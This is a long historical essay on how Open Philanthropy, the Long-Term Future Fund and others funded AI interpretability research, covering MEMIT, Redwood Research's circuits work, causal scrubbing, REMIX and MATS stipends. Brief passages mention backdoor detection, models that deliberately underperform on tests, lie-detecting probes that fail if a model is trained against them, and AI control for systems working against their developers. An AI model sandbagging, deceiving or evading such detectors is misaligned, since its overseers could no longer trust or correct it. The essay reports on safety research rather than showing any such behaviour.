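Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, published *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* on 5 November 2021, more than two months before proposals were due. He agreed with nearly all of Olah's text but wanted researchers to focus even more on tiny parts of networks. He cautioned that he was not an expert in the area.

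Christiano's main disagreement with Bergal and Beckstead was about priorities. They had expressed particular interest in scaling to larger models, but he thought researchers should mostly ignore scale for now. He argued that researchers hardly ever had a good explanation of anything, so they had few successful methods to scale. Once they knew how to explain small pieces well, he thought, they could probably automate the steps and run them efficiently on large models. He would change his mind if researchers explained many small circuits and found that the work was not getting easier or producing any general insights.

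Christiano was most interested in an experiment from the Circuits articles. The researchers had switched off a set of curve-detecting neurons, which reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3.3 per cent. Replacing the neurons with a handwritten curve detector recovered about half of the lost accuracy. He considered this the right kind of test, because a person who understands a component should be able to replace it. But the result was preliminary, the sample was small, and a crude approximation might have done as well. He suggested that a newcomer could "finish the job" by building a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. He worried that this would be hard and that other researchers would not give it enough credit.

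He also doubted that researchers could avoid polysemanticity. A transistor in a computer takes part in so many unrelated calculations that it makes little sense to ask what it represents, and he expected neurons in powerful AI systems to be similar. He acknowledged that he would have expected the same of existing models, but the Circuits researchers had replaced some neurons with simple detectors. He thought that even if most neurons had no simple meaning, people might still write an algorithm that they understood and that performed as well as the network.

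A funder who followed Christiano would have looked for slow, narrow projects and accepted that they might produce few papers. This is hard to do with two-year grants to university laboratories, where students need publications.

### The recipients

Good Ventures lists six recipients under interpretability: David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion. The list doesn't include project titles or a breakdown by research direction, so the earlier figure of about $4.2 million for interpretability is an estimate.

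Both the names and the total changed over time.

| Version of the record | Total for all directions | Changes to the interpretability names |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Ganguli added; MacDiarmid and Wang removed |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Belinkov added |

Open Philanthropy's 2022 record gave no institution for MacDiarmid or Wang, nor for two recipients in other directions, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. All four were missing from the March 2024 version, which listed only people with institutions. Staff may have moved awards to individuals into separate records, so the omission doesn't mean that the four lost their grants. But anyone who read only the latest version would wrongly conclude that the call had supported no independent researchers.

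The last increase was $904,665, and Belinkov was the only new recipient listed under any research direction. His award may account for most of the increase, which would be consistent with the $1 million maximum, but staff could also have given more to existing recipients.

### What the money supported

Bau's laboratory produced the clearest example. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented MEMIT, a method for changing thousands of facts in a language model at once, and credited "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy".

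The researchers first had to find where the model stored facts. They took a true statement that the model could complete, such as one about the sport Michael Jordan plays, and added noise to the model's representation of the name until the model was much less likely to give the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one at a time and recorded which ones helped most to recover the answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this led them to six consecutive layers near the start of the network.

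They treated the relevant weights in each layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers that encodes the subject, called a key, goes in, and a list that encodes facts about the subject comes out. To insert a batch of new facts, they calculated the change to the weights that best fitted the new associations while disturbing the old ones as little as possible:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the keys for the subjects being edited, R is the difference between the desired outputs and the layer's current ones, and C₀ summarises the keys the layer already uses. Because the formula inverts a sum that includes C₀, it makes smaller changes in directions that existing facts use heavily. The researchers applied it to one layer after another, so each supplied part of the change.

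They tested the method by inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. Afterwards the model preferred the false answer to the true one in 98.9 per cent of cases, and in 88.6 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects they had not edited, it preferred the true answer in 73.7 per cent of cases, down from 83.5 per cent before the edits. Ordinary retraining on the new facts succeeded slightly more often but left the model unable to write normal text.

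MEMIT answers part of Olah's question about how language models store facts, and it works on standard models. It meets his other conditions less well. The researchers decided in advance that a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and did not recover the algorithm the model uses to retrieve facts. They also had to edit "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". A person can evidently change what a model says about a fact without understanding everything the model does with that fact.

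The paper also does not look like a change of direction. Bau's group had already posted ROME, a method for editing one fact at a time, in February 2022, two months before the award. Meng and colleagues justified the new method mainly by the cost of keeping models up to date, and mentioned auditing only briefly at the end. The grant may well have helped them work faster or on a larger scale, but they had chosen the topic themselves.

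*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Belilovsky's group, acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy. It gives reason to doubt that people can reliably tell what a neuron in an image model does by looking at the images that activate it most. Circuits researchers routinely used such images, so the result is relevant to Olah's programme, although the paper does not identify a new circuit.

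For the other four recipients, the best public guide is the research they were known for, though it is better evidence of whom Open Philanthropy chose than of what the recipients did with the money.

| Recipient | Main approach | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Bau | Editing, with experiments to locate facts | Paper crediting Open Philanthropy |
| Belilovsky | Testing the reliability of neuron interpretations | Paper crediting Open Philanthropy |
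| Fong | Attribution for image models | Wider research |
| Ganguli | Mathematical theory of neural networks | Wider research |
| Grosse | Theory of training, and tracing outputs to training examples | Wider research |
| Belinkov | Probing and causal experiments on language models | Wider research |

None of the six had worked on the Circuits articles, and none was known mainly for reverse-engineering circuits, though some of their methods are closely related. Bau and Belinkov, for instance, intervene on a model's activations to find which parts cause a behaviour, as circuits researchers do. Still, the group looks more like a sample of academic interpretability in 2022 than a set of laboratories organised around Olah's agenda.

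The most likely reason is a shortage of suitable researchers. In early 2022 few people outside companies had experience with circuits, and those who did rarely had a university laboratory that could use a grant of several hundred thousand dollars. Open Philanthropy could either fund good researchers who used related methods or leave the money unspent. Staff may also have received strong proposals on circuits and rejected them, or some recipients may have proposed circuits work and later changed their minds. Open Philanthropy did not publish any of the applications, so outsiders cannot rule out either of these explanations.

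The awards show some continuity in whom Open Philanthropy funded. It had given Fong a doctoral fellowship in 2018, when she was already studying the internal representations of neural networks at Oxford. After the call, Bau received two further Open Philanthropy grants totaling almost $1.7 million, so staff evidently used the option to support successful recipients again. He is the only one of the six who appears among the twelve awards counted in the previous section. The call's largest effect may therefore have been to help establish a relationship between Open Philanthropy and one laboratory, which already had its own methods.

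Olah's text could also influence people who never received money. Evan Murphy commented under Bergal and Beckstead's post that he was starting to reproduce results from the Circuits articles and had struggled to find the accompanying code. In late 2022, an advertisement for Redwood Research's interpretability training programme and a beginner's guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, both linked to the post. But Neel Nanda, who wrote the guide, had already worked with Olah at Anthropic, so he didn't need the call for proposals to learn about circuits.

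## Redwood Research, a large grantee that left interpretability

Nick Beckstead, who helped run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, also investigated its first grants to Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that began working on AI alignment that year. Open Philanthropy set a research topic for the call but not for the Redwood grants. Within months Redwood had chosen to study circuits, and about a year later it began to abandon that work.

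### The grants

Three Open Philanthropy pages record grants to Redwood totaling $25.4 million. Redwood received $9,420,000 across four grants in 2021, $10,700,000 over 18 months in an award dated August 2022, and a further $5,300,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant zlYR-k8r4n* dates to June 2023. All three pages give the purpose as general support, so Redwood could spend the money on any research it liked.

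Good Ventures gives a lower total for the first round, $8,790,000 across two grants. This figure probably comes from an earlier version of the 2021 record, before Open Philanthropy added two smaller grants worth a combined $630,000.

The FTX Future Fund awarded Redwood another $6.6 million in July 2022. Redwood never received it, according to critics who examined its funding in March 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed. They estimated that a third of the money Redwood did receive went to Constellation, an office it ran for other AI safety groups, leaving about $14 million for its own work up to that point. If half of that paid for interpretability, Redwood spent about $7 million on it, nearly the total of the twelve grants counted earlier. The one-half share is a guess because Redwood did not publish a breakdown.

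### Why Redwood chose circuits

Redwood's first project was a classifier meant to stop a language model from ever continuing a story with someone getting hurt. In late 2021 the organisation divided its research between that project and interpretability. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt give the fullest account of this decision and what followed in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, several years after the events they recall. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer when it made the decision, and Greenblatt joined as a researcher soon afterwards.

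Chris Olah's group at Anthropic had shared unpublished research on transformer circuits, and Shlegeris thought the direction looked promising. Paul Christiano, who advised Redwood and sat on its board, considered it reasonable and suggested first projects. Shlegeris also believed the work would suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks this was a poor reason, since that skill turned out not to matter much.

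Open Philanthropy does not appear in this account, although it was publishing Olah's call for circuits research at about the same time. Redwood and its funder seem to have taken the idea from the same company researchers. The grants determined how many people Redwood could assign to it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Redwood's best-known interpretability result concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Bob". Bob is the indirect object, so the researchers named the task indirect object identification. Shlegeris had encouraged Rowan Wang, who came up with the project, to find the biggest circuit yet.

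To find which attention heads produced the answer, the researchers could run the model on the sentence but replace one head's output with its output on similar sentences about other people. If the model's preference for Bob over Alice shrank, the head had been carrying information needed for the task. Tracing these effects from head to head gave them a circuit. In simplified form, some heads detect that Alice appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from her, and a final group copies the remaining name into the answer.

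Redwood Research reported being surprised that some heads pass on a pointer, meaning the position in the sentence where information is stored, which later heads use to look up that information. Programmers often use pointers, but nobody had designed the model to do so.

The researchers also found that when they removed the influence of the main circuit, the model could still do the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. They did not know how or why this happened. This compensation makes removal an unreliable test of a part's importance, since removing a part that normally performs most of the task may barely affect the result.

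Redwood acknowledged that its description was much less complete than the earlier account of curve detectors in image models, and that it did not know how far the findings applied to other models or tasks. Shlegeris thinks the paper helped the field, if only by showing that circuits can be messier than researchers would like.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers had no agreed way to tell a good explanation of a circuit from a merely plausible one. Redwood developed causal scrubbing to address this. The method turns an explanation into a large set of automatic tests. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs should not matter in a given part of the network. Causal scrubbing replaces that part's activations with those from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

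One of Redwood's test cases was a small transformer trained to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head encodes only whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The strings (()) and )( both have equal numbers, although only the first is balanced. If the claim is right, replacing the head's activations on the first string with its activations on the second should not change the network's answer, because other parts of the network check the order. If the network makes mistakes after such swaps, the head was also carrying other information. For parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, the replacement activations can come from any string.

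Repeating such replacements over many inputs gives a score. Suppose the original network is right 98 per cent of the time, the network with replaced activations 74 per cent, and guessing 50 per cent. The explanation then accounts for half of the network's performance above chance.

Redwood presented the method only as a way to reject bad explanations, and a high score does not prove an explanation correct. A good explanation also has to be specific. For example, the claim that every part of the network depends on every detail of the input would pass automatically, because no two inputs would be equivalent and the test would have nothing to replace.

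### REMIX

Redwood thought it could supervise many more researchers at once now that it could use causal scrubbing to check their work. On 27 October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited applications for a paid research programme in Berkeley that winter. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, and critics later gave the same range for the number who took part. Redwood's research team had about 15 people at its largest, so REMIX was two or three times its size.

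Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no experience in interpretability. They would spend the first week learning Redwood's software and reproducing its results on brackets, indirect objects and induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. They would then work in small groups, mostly on how GPT-2 small performs a chosen behaviour. Any serious result had to go through causal scrubbing before internal review.

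The organisers hoped to find new explanations of model behaviour, recruit future employees and practise running a large research project. Shlegeris wrote in the call that he expected the research alone to be worth what the programme cost, but that they had decided to run it partly for more "boring" benefits such as training.

He also raised the serious objection that Redwood had picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He suspected that language models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations, and that simple algorithms like the one for indirect objects are exceptions. Applicants could read about this doubt before they agreed to come, and it later helped to end Redwood's interpretability work.

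Published reactions were mixed. One participant wrote that the month had taught them that life could be an order of magnitude better. The critics of March 2023, who had spoken to people who knew the projects, reported that many had failed because the participants had too little guidance from experienced researchers. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say little about what the participants found, and mostly recall losing confidence in the subject while they were teaching it.

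### Why Redwood stopped

Shlegeris and Greenblatt date the change of mind to late 2022. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. During a week's break in the programme, probably in December, Shlegeris grew steadily more doubtful that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort.

Redwood left interpretability partly because of its results with causal scrubbing. Its staff applied the method to explanations that researchers had published over the years, including some that Redwood had believed, and found the scores unimpressive.

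Greenblatt's own research had given them another. He had tried to explain how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked the question, regardless of how easy it was to answer, because it accounts for a fairly large part of what such models learn. He rewrote the models to separate the effect of single words from that of pairs, triples and so on, and read a lot of web text to see what each term responded to. He found a long list of minor rules, such as giving a word more weight if it had a capital letter, and further terms that corrected the first ones. He could not find a simple way to write it all down, or to reproduce the model's predictions without training another model.

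This experience changed how Greenblatt read other people's results. A researcher who shows that a mechanism affects a model's output may claim to have explained how the model does the task, but that mechanism may account for only a small fraction of the effect, and many others for the rest. Greenblatt cautions that his models were tiny and that the findings may not fully carry over to larger ones.

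They also struggled to say what the explanations would be for. For most of the specific safety problems they considered, there seemed to be an easier solution that did not require a detailed human-readable account of the network. In one project they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) with elaborate methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing, but simpler methods worked better.

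Some of their reasons concern Redwood more than interpretability. Greenblatt thinks he and his colleagues were not very good at running research at the time, took too long to give up on failing ideas and spent too much effort on software. Another group might have got further with the same method.

Redwood left interpretability gradually. In the first half of 2023 its researchers were still looking for problems where access to a model's activations would give them an advantage over testing its behaviour. Later that year they moved to AI control, which aims to prevent disasters even if an AI system is working against its developers. Both men now think Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, although Shlegeris still considers such research worthwhile for less ambitious purposes.

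People often give neater reasons in retrospect, but some evidence exists from the time. Shlegeris had published the "is" and "was" finding in one sentence of the REMIX call, and the critics already understood in March 2023 that Redwood would drop interpretability within about six months.

### Criticism of the funding

The critics thought Redwood had produced too little for its money. They considered the indirect-object paper good, but no more impressive than the work on modular addition, which came mainly from two independent researchers. They estimated that Redwood had about 3.5 times the yearly funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, but not 3.5 times the output. They conceded that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment. They later suggested that Redwood could have done as much research with $4–8 million over two years.

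They also questioned whether Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, many of its staff worked from Constellation, and people at the two organisations had close personal relationships with each other.

Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, accepted part of the criticism. He called growing too quickly an "unforced error" and wrote that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked at Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. Redwood still went ahead with the expansion, which Open Philanthropy's money made possible.

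Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended the research. He argued that the critics' standard would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years, because failed projects always seem doomed in hindsight.

Other commenters disagreed about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. Neel Nanda doubted that other groups would have received it, because the funder had more money than it could easily spend. Steinhardt answered that the funder's staff time was also scarce, and that Redwood had used a lot of it while some excellent academics went without grants. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then admitted being slow to contact academics whom Steinhardt had recommended. The grantmaker had spent November and December on applications from groups hit by the FTX collapse. That work tailed off in January, but the grantmaker then focused on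 a few larger grants and some writing, and regretted not having approached at least some of the academics by about February. This exchange suggests that Redwood may have hurt other interpretability researchers mainly by taking up grantmakers' attention.

### Freedom to leave, and the people who came

General support made it easier for Redwood to leave interpretability. The $10.7 million award was about four months old when Shlegeris lost confidence. If the 18-month grant started in August 2022 and Redwood spent evenly, roughly $8 million was left, and none of it depended on Redwood continuing to work on circuits. A laboratory with a project grant from the 2021 call would have found it much harder to change direction this much. Open Philanthropy also gave Redwood another $5.3 million after the change. Even the critics praised Redwood for its willingness to drop a method, which they thought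 academic groups often fail to do.

The same freedom allowed Redwood to recruit dozens of newcomers to a method that its leaders were about to give up. The harm to them was probably modest, since most came for a month or two, Redwood paid them, and they learned skills that apply to other kinds of machine learning research. Some who would otherwise have chosen something else may have stayed in interpretability, which would have affected the research agenda.

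On balance, the case fits the first reading better. Open Philanthropy did not choose circuits research for Redwood, and two of its staff advised against expanding so fast. Redwood's departure did not noticeably slow the field either, since the yearly number of interpretability papers was several times higher by 2025. The money increased the effect of Redwood's own decisions, first by paying for a big team and a bigger programme, and then by letting the organisation abandon them.

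Other researchers benefited less from what Redwood had learned. Greenblatt never published most of his work on "is" and "was". The critics pointed out that Redwood had little need to publish to inform its main funder, because Open Philanthropy's staff could ask directly. A researcher deciding in 2023 whether to work on circuits could read the indirect-object paper, but had little more than that one sentence about the larger project that had gone badly.

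## Stipends and mentoring for new researchers

Redwood Research brought dozens of newcomers to Berkeley for one winter. Others entered interpretability more gradually and mostly on their own. They took an online course, won a place on a mentoring programme, lived on a stipend for a few months, and then found a job or started an organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) helped fund every stage of this route and published a short description of most of its grants, so its records are useful for studying how newcomers chose their methods and who influenced them.

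### From an online course to a new organisation

The awards for beginners were small. In June 2023 LTFF gave Amritanshu Prasad $7,971 to spend six months studying AGI Safety Fundamentals, an alignment curriculum, and to write a summary of it. That September it gave Codruta Lugoj $7,537 for four months of practice in research engineering. One of Lugoj's aims was to get into the next round of MATS.

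MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, pairs newcomers with established researchers. In 2022 it ran for eight weeks, with mentors working from a shared office in Berkeley. Caleb Parikh, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, recalls in the fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that junior people had few ways to try alignment research before MATS. Some, he says, found mentors by sending cold emails or meeting them at conferences.

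The MATS programme lasted eight weeks, which is short for a research project, and MATS had no jobs to offer afterwards. Parikh acknowledged that its scholars had fewer natural routes into a supervised post than interns at research organisations, who may be kept on. Many scholars therefore asked LTFF for a few months' pay to continue their projects.

At MATS, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered anomalous tokens, strings in a language model's vocabulary that caused it to behave strangely. In March 2023, LTFF awarded Rumbelow $195,000 to start a company, Leap Laboratories, mainly because of that research. Open Philanthropy gave the company $230,000, mostly on an outside technical adviser's recommendation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*. But Rumbelow already had a doctorate and several interpretability publications, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*,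 so she might have stayed in the field without MATS.

### Why LTFF accepted fewer applicants

From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid 327 grants and accepted 50.0 per cent of applications. Over the next eleven months it paid 141 grants and accepted 23.7 per cent of applications, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *May 2023 to March 2024*. Both rates exclude desk rejections, which are applications that fund managers turn down without a full evaluation. Including them lowers the rates to 37.4 and 19.3 per cent.

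LTFF explains that it ran short of money. Its managers raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022, when funding for projects about the long-term future fell. They raised it several more times as the fund's own cash ran low, and the standard peaked around September 2023. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, estimated that the first increase alone would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. By July 2023 LTFF had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending.

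The figures fit this explanation. LTFF received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. It decided on about 75 a month in the later period, so a surge of newcomers can't account for the fall. The average grant stayed at about $38,000, but the fund's monthly payout dropped from roughly $760,000 to $490,000, and it made about 13 grants a month instead of 20.

In mid-2023 the managers also put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants they would otherwise have made. Some applicants did not know the status of their applications. In comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *long term future fund april 2023 grant recommendations*, one wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised for missing the messages. A scholar whose programme had just ended, and who had no savings or job, might have had to take other work during a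 wait that long.

Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of LTFF's money in 2022, so the two were not fully separate sources of funding. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing LTFF, and had helped run the 2021 call for proposals. She cautioned applicants that one funder's decision did not predict the other's. The two organisations then began to separate. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that small donors gave to LTFF, up to $3.5 million, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount.

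### Counting the interpretability grants

LTFF does not sort its grants by research method, so the rough count below relies on their purpose lines. It includes every award whose purpose line contains "interpretability", "interpretable" or the abbreviation "mech int". It covers both the long lists of grants and the longer write-ups, with each award counted once.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
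|---|---|---|
| All grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Awards naming interpretability | 13 | 28 |
| Value of those awards | $672,549 | $1,442,326 |
| Median award | $20,000 | $41,230 |
| Value as a share of all money paid | about 6% | about 27% |

The number of interpretability awards more than doubled while the fund as a whole shrank. Some of this increase comes from wording, because the later purpose lines are longer and so more likely to include the word "interpretability". In February 2023, for instance, LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study circuits in decision transformers, which are transformers trained to choose actions. The rule excludes this award because its purpose line does not contain the word. Four months later the fund gave Jay Bailey another $50,000 to work on the same project, and that award counts because its purpose line calls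 the work "interpretability".

With the clearest omissions added by hand, the totals are about $1.16 million for the earlier period and $1.67 million for the later one. Interpretability's share of these totals still roughly triples, from just under 10 per cent to 31 per cent. One anonymous award of $275,000 for an interpretability platform makes up much of the later interpretability funding, but the share would have risen without it.

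These counts are also incomplete because some recipients asked LTFF not to list them. In the later period, 13 such recipients received a total of $529,819. The list also omits a $52,000 award to Arthur Conmy, dated July 2023, which LTFF's managers later described on the website of another fund they had set up.

By the stricter rule, the 41 awards from both periods totaled $2.1 million, less than Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI for Nora Belrose's research. LTFF could support many more people with the same money because its awards each mostly paid for one person's time, usually for less than a year.

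The fund's managers announced that they would judge mechanistic interpretability applications more strictly, because other organisations were now funding and hiring in the area. They also hoped to encourage research on other approaches to AI safety. The change was a deliberate attempt to steer newcomers, but Zhang and colleagues called it mild to moderate, and many of the managers still planned to encourage people to enter the field.

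LTFF continued to make such grants. In July 2024 it awarded $60,000 to Javier Ferrando Monsonís and Oscar Balcells Obeso to spend four months studying why language models make things up, according to Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations*. The fund has not published how many interpretability applications it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the stricter standard made.

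### What the stipends paid for

Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 in August 2023 to spend six months moving into alignment research with advice from a professor at the University of Maryland. One of his goals was to solve a problem of his choice from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list by Neel Nanda.

In February 2024 LTFF gave Keith Wynroe, who had already been through MATS, $22,395 for five months to keep learning mechanistic interpretability and continue his open projects. That is about $54,000 a year, compared with $140,000 for Monson. The difference probably reflects how LTFF set stipends. Managers often started from about 70 per cent of what they thought the applicant could earn in industry, taking into account where the person would work, and compared that with the amount requested. Someone with good prospects in an expensive city could therefore get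 much more than a recent student elsewhere for similar work.

Bilal Chughtai received two grants within about two months. The first, for $48,084, paid for six months of work, supervised by Nanda, on whether attention heads share computations in the way that neurons share features. The second, for $42,460, supported research under David Bau, whose laboratory had already received Open Philanthropy money through the 2021 call. Chughtai could learn from two different research groups without enrolling in a doctoral programme at either.

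Some grants helped independent researchers reach academics. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had posted results on steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations. LTFF paid $40,000 for outside writers to help turn the posts into academic papers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues hoped this would make the research more rigorous and interest mainstream machine learning researchers in alignment. They also worried that better steering would make AI products more valuable and speed up their development. When they reported on the grant, both papers were available as preprints, but as far as they knew, no journal or conference had published them.

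Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's grant, expected that without it Bloom would look for other funding and, if that failed, apply for engineering jobs at organisations such as Redwood. Larsen encouraged him to apply for those jobs anyway, because he thought people usually did better research inside an organisation. But the jobs were scarce, and Larsen thought it better to pay Bloom to work independently than to lose him. He also considered the topic neglected. The grant may have affected both who did interpretability research and which systems they studied.

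### MATS and its scholars

LTFF was an early supporter of MATS. In June 2022 it awarded the programme $316,000, plus $27,000 for managing work that the organisers had already done. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Grants*, a list by the same grantmakers, gives the larger award as $300,000. The difference may reflect rounding or a budget change.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $289,000 in 2025 was close to the size of LTFF's main grant, and Good Ventures' $660,000 was about twice the size of that grant. The unconfirmed Coefficient Giving entry of $23.6 million, if correct, is about 75 times the size of the LTFF grant.

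This money was not originally interpretability funding. When LTFF made its grant, the programme had seven mentors: Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao, Alex Gray, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Mark Xu. Most of them were better known for other kinds of alignment research. Hubinger had been an LTFF manager until at least late 2021. By mid-2023 the programme had 15 mentors.

LTFF's lists also give some idea of what scholars studied afterwards. Across the two periods, the fund gave $938,206 in 23 awards to people working on a MATS project or continuing after one, almost three times what it gave to the programme itself. Only five of the 23 purpose lines mention interpretability. Four more describe related work, such as finding a model's concepts in its activations. Most of the others concern different subjects, including debate between AI systems, adversarial training, and models that deliberately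 underperform on tests.

Judging by the scholars who sought LTFF funding, MATS does not seem to have trained mainly interpretability researchers in those years. But scholars whom companies hired straight from the programme would not have needed a stipend. If companies were especially keen to hire scholars who worked on interpretability, as LTFF's managers suggested, these awards underrepresent such scholars.

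Parikh thought MATS was vital for training new alignment researchers. It had many more qualified applicants than places, and he wrote that the vast majority of fellows reported a positive experience. But he gave no response rate, and a satisfied fellow may still leave the field. The high demand also makes the programme's effect hard to measure, because mentors chose people who already looked promising, and some of them would probably have become researchers anyway.

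### Neel Nanda's career

Nanda worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, then did interpretability research on his own with a $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. He now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to his Manifund profile. The grant may have helped him establish himself as an independent researcher, but he had already learned the approach at Anthropic.

Nanda's mentoring soon became a reason to fund other people. Conmy received $52,000 for six months' work with Nanda. He planned to study why some attention heads in the indirect-object circuit push the model away from the right name. He had already co-written the paper that described the circuit. In *Arthur Conmy*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund praises that research and mentions Nanda's success with an earlier student, Wes Gurnee. Conmy and his collaborators produced a paper early in the grant period.

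LTFF made at least three other awards that depended partly on Nanda: Chughtai's first grant; Monson's grant, whose goal came from the list of open problems; and $7,400 for an anonymous scholar who continued a MATS project under him. Together with Conmy's, these grants came to $177,484, about two and a half times what Open Philanthropy had given Nanda.

Nanda also awards money directly as a Manifund regrantor. His recent awards include $15,000 and $5,400 for interpretability research, and $19,200 for a project titled "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". Subliminal learning is the transfer of traits from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to them. The project's title suggests the recipient was one of Nanda's scholars. If so, he helped select the person for the programme, supervised the project and then funded more of it.

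His largest known award went outside his own research area. According to Manifund, he invited Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000 in 2025. Forethought studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

### How a mentor's preferences spread

A mentor with far more qualified applicants than places will probably prefer people who think about problems in a familiar way. The mentor then helps each scholar find a project that is feasible in a couple of months. Scholars practise the methods their project requires and meet others who use them. When they apply for a stipend, the work they can show is what they did with the mentor, who is also an obvious person to ask for a reference.

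LTFF's $167,480 grant to Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues shows how much references could matter. At MATS they had begun extending a method by Colin Burns and his co-authors for finding out whether a model internally represents a statement as true. The method looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent answers. If the model assigns statement q a probability P(q), for example, then

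P(q) + P(not q) = 1

The team wanted to add constraints that involve two statements. One possible constraint is that "p and q" can never be more probable than p alone.

Larsen also evaluated this application and had doubts. He thought the method might help developers notice that a model was being dishonest, but would stop working if they trained the model against the detector. None of the four applicants had an established research record. Larsen became much more enthusiastic after strong references from Burns and from Wentworth, a MATS mentor. Burns knew the method better than almost anyone, but he also had an obvious reason to think it was worth extending.

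MATS also affected how LTFF judged applicants from outside the programme. When Gabriel Mukobi applied for help with a master's degree, the managers compared him with MATS graduates who were close to the fund's threshold. They decided he was better than the typical graduate at motivating himself and setting a research direction, and awarded him $40,680.

Recipients could still change research topics. LTFF began paying Logan Smith in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. By September he was studying how rewards during training shape a system's values, and by October 2023 the fund was paying him to work on sparse autoencoders. Hoagy Cunningham also changed topics, moving from research on hidden messages in a model's representations to a MATS project on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders. LTFF had supported both of them before they began working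 on the method, so it cannot have initially chosen them for that work.

They published their results around the same time that Anthropic published similar research. Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF manager who described Smith's grant, considered the work of both groups among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in interpretability and AI safety. A senior researcher who read an early version strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but did not feel qualified to settle the question. He also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had supported to work on sparse autoencoders. If he was right, charitable funding paid for part of the training of some Anthropic staff.

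LTFF's managers sometimes funded people whose methods they doubted. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with much of Alexander Turner's research direction, yet he recommended $220,000 for Turner to spend a year on interpretability and shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values. Habryka thought Turner did good work within the approach he had chosen. He also wanted to reward research that had shown him he was at least partly wrong about a direction he considered unpromising.

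## Grants for methods other than circuits

The main funders paid for several methods other than circuit analysis, so Oliver Habryka's support for Alexander Turner was not unusual. Four of the twelve Open Philanthropy awards counted earlier went to Nora Belrose, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Atticus Geiger's group, and Leap Labs. None of these recipients was known mainly for tracing circuits, yet together they received $4.6 million of the $7.4 million total. This variety alone doesn't show that the money changed anything, since most of these researchers already had their methods when they applied.

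### Nora Belrose at EleutherAI

Open Philanthropy granted $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose's research at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began as an online community building open language models. The grant averages about $660,000 a year, enough for a small team.

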